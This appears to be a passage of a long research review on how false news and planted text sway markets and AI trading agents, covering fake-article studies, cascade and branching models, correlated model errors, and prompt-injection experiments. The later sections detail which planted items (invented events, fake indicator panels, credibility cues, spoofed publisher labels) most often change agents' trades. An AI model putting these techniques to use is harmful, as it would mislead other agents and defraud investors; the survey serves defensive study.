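Advisor Perspectives (2018) describes a study with a conflicting result, in which prices reacted no differently to false articles than to a matched set of other articles, over both short and long periods. The choice of comparison articles may explain the disagreement. Company size does not, because the companies in that study were also tiny, averaging $41.3 million in market value. Researchers agree more about how much attention false stories attract. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which also used articles from an SEC crackdown, found that false stories drew significantly more attention than legitimate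 ones.

Kogan and colleagues then looked at how trading after true articles changed once the public learned of the investigation. In the 2019 draft, trading volume after any article on these websites fell by 5.2%. The published paper, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), reports a drop of 23.5% for small companies. Volume also fell after articles on Motley Fool, a competing site the SEC had not investigated. It did not fall after *Wall Street Journal* or *New York Times* articles, press releases or company filings, so a general loss of interest in news is an unlikely explanation.

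Readers had become more suspicious but no better at spotting fakes. The words "fake" and "fraud" appeared more often in the comments, but Kogan and colleagues found that their frequency under an article did not help predict whether it was false. If readers can't tell which articles are false, it is reasonable for them to trust all of them less, and this may even have been better than their earlier trust. But it still hurt the honest writers on those websites. Agents that post to a shared channel would be in the same position, since one unreliable agent could make readers trust all the others less.

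Software might separate true articles from false ones better than people do. The attention study reports that the website's editors had only a modest ability to detect false stories, while machine-learning algorithms detected them successfully. Kogan and colleagues got less encouraging results from the linguistic algorithm they used on some 350,000 articles. It made few errors on articles of known origin, but only because they set it so strictly that it left most articles unclassified. It marked 2.8% of the total as false.

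Timing might also help readers guard against false articles. A study of 125,475 articles, publicised by the University of Colorado (2025), found that writers published more false articles in the days before a company's quarterly results, when uncertainty was highest. The articles lost their influence once the results were out. A reader could be more cautious in those days without judging any single article, but most of what agents write about has no such date.

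### Companies that write for machines

Any detector based on wording gives writers a reason to change their wording. According to *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), companies had begun to do this well before language models could write their reports.

The data come from the download logs of the SEC's EDGAR database. A visitor counted as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. By that measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Five of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were well-known quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

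Companies could expect many machine readers if machines had often downloaded their recent filings, and these companies wrote reports that software could parse more easily, for example with clearly marked tables and numbers. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful association with it. Making reports easier to parse is harmless and probably useful.

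The changes in wording are more troubling, and a natural experiment makes them easier to attribute to machines. In 2011 the finance scholars Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents, and it soon became a standard tool for trading software. Before then, people who measured tone had mostly used a general dictionary from psychology. If companies were writing for machines, they would have started avoiding the words on the new list in 2011 without changing how they used the negative words in the old dictionary.

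Up to 2010, companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed parallel trends in their use of negative words. After 2011, the companies with many machine readers used fewer of the newly listed negative words than the others did, but there was no such break for words in the older dictionary. The change was stronger at companies that needed to raise money soon and weaker at those that faced a high risk of lawsuits. Cao and colleagues found a similar shift after 2018, when Google released the language model BERT. BERT classifies whole sentences, so avoiding listed words was no longer enough.

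Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC was also requiring companies to publish their accounts in a machine-readable format. That could explain some of the tidier tables, but it probably doesn't explain why companies changed their use of words on one list and not the other. A download is only a sign that a machine might read the report, and executives may also have learned of the new list from human analysts who used it. Even so, the timing and the difference between the two lists make a good case that companies adjusted their language to the software.

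Some executives openly chose their words with algorithms in mind. Luke Ellis, head of the hedge fund company Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up, and described "a game of cat and mouse" between executives and machines. Man Group itself used AI to manage substantial parts of its money.

### When the writer is a program too

Cao and colleagues also set out a simple model of the game. A machine reader receives a signal

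s = v + τ + ε

where v is the true quality of the company, τ is the favourable tone that the company has added, and ε is noise from imperfect reading. Clearer formatting shrinks ε. The machine then trades more confidently on s, so the price responds more to whatever is in s, including τ. A company that makes its report easier to read thereby also makes its spin more profitable. The costs of spin, such as lawsuits and a damaged reputation, keep τ from growing without limit.

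The companies with the most to gain and the least to fear add a larger τ, so a reader can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every company's tone score. The score therefore partly measures how badly a company needs money, although its reader thinks it measures something else.

Replacing the human writer with a language model would make it easier to find wording that scores well with the programs that read it. Cao and colleagues mention reports that investor relations departments already run drafts through algorithms before publication. A program could test a thousand drafts overnight, perhaps against the same commercial model that its readers use, and keep the one that scores best. That draft could be misleading even if every sentence in it were true. A program rewarded for the reaction to its posts could also arrive at such wording by trial and error, without anyone intending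 to mislead. The risk of a lawsuit would restrain the program only if its owner took that risk into account.

The reader would also be easier to mislead. People can compare a cheerful report with what they know of the company, and the 30-second correction in the RavenPack study may have depended on such readers. Two programs built on the same model are likely to miss the same problems, so the second would tend to approve what the first had learned to write. An agent can reduce this danger by giving more weight to facts that are hard to fake, such as audited figures, and less to tone. Cao and colleagues warn of "manipulation and collusion" in their summary for Columbia Law School's blog, but their evidence is about companies acting separately and doesn't show collusion.

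### Price jumps with no news behind them

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist at the Paris investment firm Capital Fund Management, has argued for years that text, bad or otherwise, does not cause most sudden price moves.

Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008), in *Stock price jumps*, matched American share prices, minute by minute, with news from Dow Jones. They counted a jump whenever

|r(t)| > s × m(t)

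where r(t) is the return in one minute, m(t) is the average size of the one-minute returns over two hours, and s sets how unusual the minute has to be. With s at 4, about 160 shares had 177,674 jumps in 149 trading days, or seven to eight per share per day. Over the same period there were 6,443 news items about those companies. Even if every item had caused a jump, news would have explained less than 4% of them.

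Most news items caused no jump in price. The chance of a jump only about doubled in the two minutes after an item, and on average prices eventually became calmer than they had been before it. (Companies tend to announce their biggest surprises when the market is closed.) News about the whole economy did not explain most jumps either. The physicists counted every minute in which about a tenth of the shares jumped together as economic news, but such minutes accounted for only 13% of the individual jumps, or 21% when they added jumps across an industry.

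The paper's explanation is that very little liquidity is available at any moment. The offers in an order book add up to between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a company's value. For a company worth $4 billion, that is $40,000 to $400,000. Market makers cancel their offers at the first sign of trouble, which can be just an ordinary fluctuation in orders. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the findings on the flash crash of May 2010.

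Extra volatility also faded faster after jumps with news. It fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the jump, compared with 1/√t after jumps without news. So 25 minutes after a jump, 4% of the first minute's extra volatility remained if there was news and 20% if there was not. Using five years of data on 300 shares, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, found that jumps after news came abruptly, while the others followed a period of accelerating volatility. This difference was clear enough to sort large jumps into the two classes without looking at the news. A regulator could use this kind of test to decide whether to start an investigation by looking for a planted text or examining the order book.

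The strength of the counterweight depends on the size of the move. In the 2008 data, the number of jumps above a threshold s fell roughly as s⁻⁴, but the number linked to news fell only as s⁻²·⁷, so each doubling of the threshold multiplied the share linked to news by about 2.5. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010), a later paper by Bouchaud, extrapolates these curves and finds that jumps with news would outnumber those without only at about 60 times the normal movement, which is far outside the data. Still, the trend suggests that text matters more for the extreme moves people worry about than for everyday ones.

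"No news" also means no news in the feed that the researchers used. The 2008 study, whose data ended in August 2006, counted only items with the company's name in the headline. It would have missed a rumour on a message board, and a similar study of April 2013 would have missed the false tweet about the White House. Adding Reuters stories increased the number of items by 26% and left the conclusions unchanged, so a few missing sources would not overturn the result. The finding that text explains a minority of jumps seems reliable, but the exact share is uncertain and could be higher now that far more programs read far more kinds of text.

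### Language models as readers

Most of these data predate trading with language models. RavenPack's errors date from 2009 to 2012, and the Bloomberg articles end in 2014. Research with newer tools has so far focused on how much information a language model can extract from the news. Blockworks' *The new math of new news* describes one such study, *The Inefficient Pricing of News*. The study used language models to turn articles about large American companies into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It found that markets are surprisingly slow to absorb news.

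That result is compatible with price reactions that are over in two minutes, because the two results measure different things. The RavenPack study compares the first five seconds with the next two minutes and ignores whatever comes later. A program needs only a score for tone to identify a refusal as bad for Halden. Working out what the refusal means for Halden's suppliers and its next loan takes more thought, and the price may well take days to reflect those effects. If so, language models are more useful for careful reading than for fast reading.

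A study of what the news predicts cannot show whether AI trading agents would make prices more fragile. The RavenPack study could address that question for RavenPack's own software, because the company had kept a record of what each version sent to customers. A comparable test for AI agents would need archived outputs from a model that many traders had used, along with better readings of the same articles. Vendors of trading agents could start keeping such an archive now at little cost.

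### What the averages hide

An average distortion of half a basis point overstates the effect of most articles, but it could also hide a rare disaster. In the RavenPack sample of relevant articles, the median price change in the first five seconds was zero. If one wrongly scored article in 10,000 had knocked 10% off a share price and the rest had done what the study found, the average would be only 0.1 basis points higher, about half the standard error of the estimate. The study also leaves out the first and last 20 minutes of each trading day and any share with very wide gaps between offers to buy and to sell, where a bad score might do more damage.

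When a news-scoring service is usually reliable, its rare errors may do more harm. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that prices reacted more strongly to RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had predicted returns well over the previous six months. A one-standard-deviation improvement in that track record increased the effect by 57% to 100%. It is sensible to rely more on a source that has been right, but this gives the source the most influence just before its first serious mistake. A manipulator could build up that influence by publishing accurate reports for half a year.

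The economists measured the score's track record by whether shares moved in the direction it predicted within two minutes, and a program could easily do the same. If enough programs trade on a score, prices will tend to follow it for a while whether or not it is right, and the score will seem reliable.

Averaging over articles also ignores when the errors happen. Other traders can deal with a vendor's errors one at a time if it misjudges a thousand articles on a thousand different days. But if an update to a popular language model makes it misread the same phrase in a thousand company reports on one morning, all the programs that use the model would be selling at once, and the traders who normally buy from them would have to fund a thousand purchases within a few minutes. The average error per article could be the same in both cases.

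## Models of how one mistaken action sets off others

Mistakes can cluster because agents share a flaw or because one mistake sets off the next. Economists and physicists have simple models of both, which also help show what researchers would have to measure in real agents.

### Why the third agent copies the first two

An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each actor copies earlier ones and ignores its own evidence. Banerjee described the idea in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a version that is easier to work through.

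Suppose several manufacturers use purchasing agents that must decide in turn whether to drop a supplier that may be about to go bankrupt. Each agent publishes its decision but not its reasons. Each has one piece of private evidence, such as its own record of late deliveries, which points to the right conclusion 70% of the time. The supplier is in fact sound, but before seeing any evidence the agents consider it equally likely to be failing or sound.

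The first agent follows its own evidence, so it has a 30% chance of dropping the supplier. If it does, the second agent can infer what the first one's evidence was. If the second agent's own evidence also points to failure, it drops the supplier too. If it points the other way, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second agent tosses a coin.

The third agent now sees two drops. The first agent must have had evidence of failure, and the second probably did. If the supplier were failing, two drops would have a probability of 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, where 0.85 is the 0.7 chance that the second agent's evidence agrees plus half of the 0.3 chance that it doesn't. If the supplier is sound, the figure is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. So if the third agent's own evidence points to a sound supplier, the probability of failure is still

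(0.595 × 0.3) ÷ (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57

The third agent therefore drops the supplier even though its own evidence favors keeping it, and given what the agent knows, it is right to do so. But because its decision no longer depends on its own evidence, the fourth agent learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice, as does every agent after that.

If the first two agents disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third starts afresh. That happens 21% of the time. The chance that a wrong cascade forms sooner or later is therefore 0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 25%. For evidence that is right with probability p, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch give the chance of a correct cascade as

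p(p + 1) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

An agent that decided alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so seeing the actions of a thousand predecessors hardly helps. If the first 21 agents had published their evidence instead, most of it would have been misleading less than 3% of the time.

Wrong cascades are also easy to break, in theory. A thousand drops are no stronger evidence against the supplier than the first two. If one agent published evidence that the supplier was sound, the next agent with similar evidence would put the chance of failure at 36% and keep buying. This works only if the agents know that most of the drops were copies. An agent that treated each drop as separate evidence would ignore the correction.

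Giving the first agent slightly better evidence than the others can make the whole chain wrong more often. Suppose the first agent's evidence is right 71% of the time. A second agent with contrary evidence now copies the first instead of tossing a coin, because the first agent's evidence is a little better than its own. Everyone else copies too, and the whole chain is wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of later research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), mentions an old remedy. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. The equivalent for agents would be to let the one with the best reputation publish last.

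### What a moving price does to a cascade

Avery and Zemsky (1998) objected in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that each purchase in a market raises the price the next buyer pays. This matters for the whole comparison between markets and other agent chains, because in the supplier example copying costs the thousandth agent no more than the third.

In a simple example that ignores the gap between buying and selling prices, a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, and a market maker always sets the price at the share's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at $50. A trader with good news buys, which moves it to $70, and a second purchase moves it to $84. The third trader has bad news, which cancels out one of the two pieces of good news, so this trader values the share at $70 and does best to sell at $84. No cascade forms,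 because every trade still reveals the trader's evidence.

The protection weakens when traders are unsure about more than the share's value. Avery and Zemsky found that herding returns if traders also don't know whether anything has happened, but this need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades made in a herd. If traders can't tell how well informed the others are either, herding can briefly push prices well away from the share's value. *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (Park and Sabourian, 2011) describes further conditions under which rational traders herd in an efficient market. Traders normally have both doubts after a planted headline. Nobody watching prices on the morning of 7 April 2025 knew whether the buyers had inside knowledge or had only read a post on X.

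Researchers have now tested language models in laboratory versions of both situations. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four models to repeat a trading experiment with a moving price that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals. The professionals ignored their own evidence in about 20% of decisions and the models in 0–9%, and when the models did so, they traded against the trend. If anything, the models relied too much on their own evidence. The models tested were older ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

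Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found nearly the opposite in a setting with no price. They adapted the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four songs from a list of titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups saw how many recommendations each song already had, and a control group did not. The researchers tested 13 models, using 168,480 agents in all.

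When agents could see the counts, their recommendations moved away from the control group's choices about nine times as far as in the human experiment. When the list also put the most recommended songs first, they moved about four times as far as in the human experiment. In that version, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to the control group did. More capable models herded less, and three of them had slightly more predictable results than people when the list was in order of popularity.

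The human benchmark is only a rough comparison, because people listened to the songs and agents only read the words. The two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, so they can't prove that the price made the difference. But the contrast is what we would expect from Avery and Zemsky's argument.

Where agents exchange text, someone has to build a substitute for the market price. A supplier that loses customers may offer discounts, which would eventually reward an agent for going against the crowd, but doubting a false claim about a security flaw becomes no more rewarding as more agents repeat it. The simplest substitute is for agents to publish their evidence along with their decisions. Publishing a probability instead of a yes or no also helps. If the first purchasing agent reports a 70% chance that a supplier will fail and the second reports 50%, the third can work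 out that the second had evidence in the supplier's favor. However, wrong cascades can still form if agents are rewarded only for being exactly right. In Banerjee's model, actors choose from a continuous range but earn nothing for a near miss, so they copy an earlier choice exactly.

Agents could in principle be better than traders at avoiding such chains of mistakes, because text can include the reasons behind an action and a price can't. They lose that advantage whenever a summary includes the conclusion but leaves out the evidence.

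### How many posts one post sets off

Cascade theory explains why an agent copies, but not how far a mistake travels. For that, the useful number is the branching ratio n, the average number of further actions that one action directly sets off. One post sets off n reposts on average, those set off n² more, and so on, for a total of

S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + …

Multiplying the series by n gives the same series without its first term, so nS = S − 1 and S = 1 ÷ (1 − n). The formula holds only if n is below 1. The average cluster, including the original post, contains two posts when n is 0.5 and ten when n is 0.9.

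Suppose each post has ten readers, and each reader acts on a false post and reposts it with probability 0.08. Then n is 0.8, and a false post leads to a cluster of five on average. At a probability of 0.09 the average is ten, and at 0.099 it is a hundred. At 0.12, n is 1.2 and there is no finite average, because the cluster can grow without limit, or in practice until it runs out of agents that have not seen the claim.

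If a reader's gullibility rose from 0.08 to 0.12, few people would notice by testing it alone, because it would still ignore 88% of false posts. Adding readers has the same effect, since thirteen readers at 0.08 also bring n above 1. Similarly, Wang and Saxena use published success rates for planted instructions to calculate that one compromised agent can start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even when the readers run on the model that best resisted such instructions in a recent test.

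Even with n at 1.2, about 66% of false posts die out because all their early readers happen to ignore them. A short trial can thus mislead in either direction. *EVOMAL* (2026) models the spread of poisoned code among agents that reuse one another's work as a branching process, and notes that five rounds can be too few to tell extinction from saturation. A hundred infected items would lead to about 33 new ones in the fifth round with n at 0.8, and about 249 with n at 1.2. In a trial that starts with only two or three items, chance could easily hide this difference.

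### Hawkes processes and a dispute about markets

Real posts and trades have timestamps, and a Hawkes process uses them. It gives the expected rate of events at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news, and the sum runs over all past events i. The function φ describes how much an event raises the rate of later ones and how fast that effect fades. The total area under φ is the branching ratio n. If outside causes set off six posts an hour, the average rate including reposts is μ ÷ (1 − n), which is 12 an hour when n is 0.5 and 60 when n is 0.9.

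In a Hawkes process, n is also the fraction of events that other events set off. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to 24 million price changes in the E-Mini futures contract. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, which they linked to the growth of automated trading. The estimate reached 0.95 during the crash of 6 May 2010 but hardly changed on 27 April 2010, when prices fell by a similar amount after a credit agency downgraded Greece's debt.

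If the estimates are right, they could give early warning of a crash that trading itself is driving. But *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) reports a very different history from almost the same data, with n close to 1 throughout 1998–2011 and no upward trend.

Most of the difference comes from how long each team let an event's influence last. Filimonov and Sornette analysed windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that influence fades exponentially. Hardiman and colleagues allowed it to fade slowly over weeks. To test their explanation, Hardiman's team generated artificial data with n fixed at 1 and reactions that got faster over the years. When they applied the earlier method to this data, it wrongly gave values of n that were below 1 and rose over time. Both teams accept that short-term reactions have increased. The total value of n is much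 less certain, and the uncertainty matters most near 1, where an increase from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cluster ten times as large.

Another problem is more serious for agents, because events can cluster without causing each other. One simple estimator needs only the number of events in each period:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean ÷ variance)

*Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) applies the estimator to company failures and warns that the economic cycle may distort the result. The forged security notice shows how a shared cause can do this. It made 400 online shops remove their payment software within an hour. If no shop had removed it in the other 999 hours of a 1,000-hour period, the mean would be 0.4 removals an hour and the variance about 160. The estimator would then give an n of 0.95, although no shop reacted to another. Someone who has only the timestamps can therefore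 mistake a common-input failure for a chain reaction.

### Ten forecasters worth about 1.4

The shops' agents failed together because they read the same notice in the same way. The model for this case starts with N judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r. If r is 0, one judge's mistakes are no guide to another's, and if r is 1, they always make the same ones. An average of their answers is as reliable as an average from

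N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent judges. However large N gets, this effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ r. If r is 0.5, a million judges are worth two.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured r for language models in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, the source of the figure that ten language-model forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Setting the formula equal to 1.4 with N = 10 gives 1 + 9r ≈ 7.14, so r is about 0.68.

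Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, made forecasts by betting against each other in a simulated market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70. In a separate test of four small models, the average correlation between copies of the same model was 0.68. Groups of 5 to 40 agents were equivalent to between 1.41 and 1.48 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

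The questions came from a quiz about common misconceptions, so the agents were not really forecasting. Models can be expected to err together on misconceptions that are common online. Some questions are also harder than others, which would make even unrelated people's errors correlate. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't isolate that effect.

Comparing copies of one model with different models avoids some of this problem, because all of them faced the same questions. Between different models, r was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The gap between this and the 0.68 for copies is a fairer measure of what sharing a model adds. Much of the gap seems to come from preference training, a late stage that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In the larger of two versions of the open model Tulu 3, this stage raised accuracy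 from 68% to 78%, but it also raised the correlation between the copies' mistakes from 0.47 to 0.75.

Better models may not solve the problem. Begin and colleagues cite a survey of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found widespread correlated errors that increased with capability. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, helped somewhat, lowering r from 0.60 to 0.44 without an evident loss of accuracy. The quiz contained no well-made forgeries, so it did not test whether a sceptic's role would help against them.

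For a common-input failure, the chance that all the agents are wrong at once matters more than the accuracy of the average. Suppose a forged notice fools each of ten agents with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, it fools all ten about six times in a million. If their errors have a correlation r of 0.68, the probability also depends on the pattern of the errors. In the simplest pattern, the agents respond identically 68% of the time and independently otherwise, so the notice fools all ten about 20% of the time.

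### What it would take to estimate the models for real agents

For relay errors, cascade theory applies when the receiving agents have their own evidence, and the branching ratio applies when the question is how far the mistake spreads. A common-input failure is better described as a set of correlated errors.

| Model | Number to estimate | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | How often agents abandon correct evidence | The same decisions with and without sight of earlier ones |
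| Branching process | n | A record of which item set off each action |
| Correlated readers | r | Separate answers to the same items, and the correct answers |

Cascades are the easiest to collect data on, because an experimenter can control what an agent sees. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave language models private evidence of a stated accuracy, such as a symptom that points to appendicitis two times in three, and then the opinions of one to three advisers. The same cases must also be run without the advisers, to show how the models answer on their own. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models working in sequence agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. At that rate, 99% of errors would remain after ten handovers. But copies of one model might have made the same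 error separately, and only a run without the earlier answers can rule that out.

The branching ratio could be measured more directly for AI agents than for markets. Nobody records which earlier trade prompted a trader to sell, so the physicists had to infer it from timing. An agent's operator can log every text the agent read before it acted. If a thousand posts led directly to 800 further posts, n is 0.8 and no statistical model is necessary. When an agent read six posts before acting, the cause is harder to identify, but the operator can rerun the decision with one post removed. Public data are less complete. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, cites a public archive of the network's posts. Such an archive can show which agent replied to which, but not what an agent read without replying or what it did elsewhere.

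Looking for a single value of n may also be a mistake. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small open model 200 times per situation whether it would share a political post, given how many of its contacts had done so. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the model shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

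A test with isolated posts could therefore estimate n as close to zero and miss the danger. In one type of simulated network, a post reached half of the thousand agents once somewhere between 6% and 15% of them had shared it at the start. Baumann and Starnini could predict the outcome of these simulations from the individual responses alone. But their agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the method will probably work less well on agents that read the whole discussion.

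Estimating r requires items that the agents sometimes misjudge, ideally of the kind that cause accidents, because a correlation measured on quiz questions may not hold for forged notices. Measuring it for forged notices would require a set of realistic forgeries mixed with genuine notices, with every agent judging each notice separately.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) combines contagion between agents and the risk from a shared model in one mathematical framework. In this framework, splitting agents into separate groups reduces contagion but doesn't remove the shared-model risk, and adding more agents doesn't dilute it. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, and they describe calibration to real data as the central open problem.

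The two kinds of link can also combine in a way that an average doesn't show. Suppose that in the earlier example, where each post has ten readers and a reposting probability of 0.08, all the readers run on the same model and always respond alike. Then 92% of false posts fool none of them and 8% fool all ten. The branching ratio averaged over all posts is still below 1, at 0.8. But a post that fools the first ten readers will fool their readers too, so its own branching ratio is 10. Two rounds of reposting would bring it to a hundred new accounts. A test with a dozen false posts would have about a one in three chance of including no such post.

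## Experiments that give trading agents false news

Experimenters can directly measure how often planted text fools a trading agent, a figure used in the last section's models. They run the agent twice on the same market data, once with an invented item in its news feed and once without, and compare its decisions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which planted text changes the agent's decision. Rates published in 2026 range from below 10% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the tests were designed.

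### One invented item, 15 stocks

Wang and Saxena ran the most detailed of these tests, with about 10,000 decisions. Most came from the small agent described earlier, which makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper and older models. The agent received daily prices and technical indicators, such as moving averages, for 15 American stocks. For each planted text and stock,

success rate = (1/R) × Σ 1[π(m, x + A) ≠ π(m, x)]

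Here π(m, x) is the agent's decision on market data m and genuine text x, A is the planted text, and R is the number of repeats, ten in the main test. The bracket equals 1 if the action or the number of shares differs from the original decision, and 0 otherwise. Any change counts, even if an attacker would not want it. To check whether decisions changed by chance, the researchers also ran each genuine feed ten more times with nothing planted, and none of the 150 decisions changed.

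False or slanted information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, while planted instructions to abandon its rules changed it in 14%.

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| An invented event | 79.1% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected facts | 52.5% |
| A general claim about market mood | 50.7% |
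| Instructions that claim authority | 22.8% |
| Other instructions (three kinds) | 6.7–16.9% |

Two of the invented events, each about 30 words long, changed the decision on every stock in every run. In a smaller test on three stocks, a planted item still changed the decision every time, even among 240 other headlines. However, those headlines were general market commentary, so none of them contradicted the planted item.

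The evidence is narrower than the figure of 10,000 decisions suggests. The main test used a single trading day, so it had only 15 starting points, and repeating the same question to a nearly deterministic model adds little. Success ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, but one day of data isn't enough to show that Amazon is always the easier target. Planted instructions also changed about half of the Amazon decisions and none of the Apple ones, so the agent may have been close to changing its decision on Amazon that day.

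### Acting on news is the agent's job

Planted instructions mostly fail because they conflict with the task the agent already has, but false news does not. An agent that sells Halden after a false report of a regulator's refusal has done what its owner asked, and a monitor that looks for broken rules will find none.

The same report could appear, word for word, whether or not the regulator has refused Halden's medicine, so reading it more closely does not help. A filter that sees only the text must give the same verdict in both cases, and it can block the false report only by blocking the true one too. It may still catch clumsy fakes, but an attacker can copy the style of real news. Wang and Saxena limit this argument to filters that judge a single item by its wording, because provenance, corroboration and the agent's own market data can add information that the text lacks.

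Nor can the agent simply wait until it is almost certain. Suppose that keeping Halden shares through a real refusal would cost 20%, while selling on a false report and buying back later would cost 3%. Selling then pays if

p × 20 > (1 − p) × 3

where p is the probability that the report is true. That is the case whenever p is above 13%, so a sensible agent will sell on reports that it thinks are probably false. An attacker only has to make a report plausible enough to pass that mark.

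### Marks of credibility

The agent did not act on every false report. Wang and Saxena took a false report of a chief executive's arrest that had misled the agent every time, and removed either the reference to an official source or the words that presented it as breaking news. Either change cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, although the alleged arrest was the same. Describing claims as unconfirmed cut success by 60–80%. The agent was evidently responding to signs of credibility that are easy to fake. Real breaking news has the same signs, so an agent that ignored them would miss real events.

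This test was much smaller than the main one, with five texts, each on a single stock, and five runs per version. The fall to 0% comes from one of the texts. One of the details removed was a trading halt, which is arguably evidence in its own right. Reports that named a different company changed the agent's decision only 7% of the time, so the agent did check which company a report was about.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that the source named on an article made no difference. They tested programs that forecast world events after retrieving articles from a collection of 17.4 million, using 500 questions whose answers were already known. Five planted articles moved one program's forecasts by about 21 percentage points in the intended direction, whether the label named a major newswire, an obscure website or an outlet that appeared often in the collection. This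 result may be compatible with Wang and Saxena's, since Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to the article and Wang and Saxena changed the wording. Lu and Zhang also used much smaller models.

If a model ignores the publisher's name, other software has to enforce any rule about sources. Accepting only articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers stopped the planted articles completely, but they worked as well as before once Lu and Zhang put the names of accepted publishers on them. A list of trusted sources therefore needs a way to verify that an article came from the publisher it names.

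### What the agent was about to do

The invented panel of indicators changed 91% of the agent's decisions to hold and 12% of its decisions to buy. A false panel can give the agent a reason to trade when it had none, but it is less able to overturn a purchase that the genuine indicators support. Invented events changed 69% of decisions to hold and 100% of decisions to buy.

The attacks' success also depended on the owner's settings. In a test on five stocks, 70% of attacks worked against an agent told to trade aggressively and 28% against one told to be conservative. The conservative setting helped only on stocks the agent had planned to hold. On the two it had planned to buy, 70% of attacks still worked.

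Some of the successes may have had no financial effect. In the main test the agent owned no shares, and its original decision on ten of the 15 stocks was to hold. A change from "hold" to "sell" after bad news counted as a success. But the agent's instructions describe selling only as a way to close an existing position, so it may have been trying to sell shares it did not have. Wang and Saxena seem to treat such orders as short sales, which the instructions never mention. Cancelled purchases are more convincing, and invented events changed every planned purchase in the main test.

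In the tests where the agent owned shares, it had already decided to sell them, whether they had made or lost money, so no planted text changed its decision. These tests therefore can't show how false news would affect an agent that wanted to keep its shares.

### Larger models and labelled fakes

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs each.

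| Model | All five texts | Invented events | Invented indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% | 60% |

GPT-4o apparently detected that the invented indicators contradicted the genuine ones in its data, which contained nothing that could contradict an invented arrest. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, never acted on the invented events for the two stocks it had planned to hold, but it did so in 33–100% of runs on the other three. For those two stocks, it may have given the claim less weight or taken into account that it had no shares to sell. The GPT-5 figures are less certain because users can't turn down that model's randomness, so some of its changes of decision may have been due to chance.

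In these tests, as in most of the benchmark, the researchers had marked the planted text as adversarial. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the texts were marked, but did so in 46% of trials when the same texts appeared as ordinary headlines. The rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%, while two other small models changed their decisions in about 70% of trials either way. The ordinary headlines also came first in the feed, so their position may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company that tests its agent only with marked texts could conclude that a vulnerable model is safe.

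### Debate and hierarchical review

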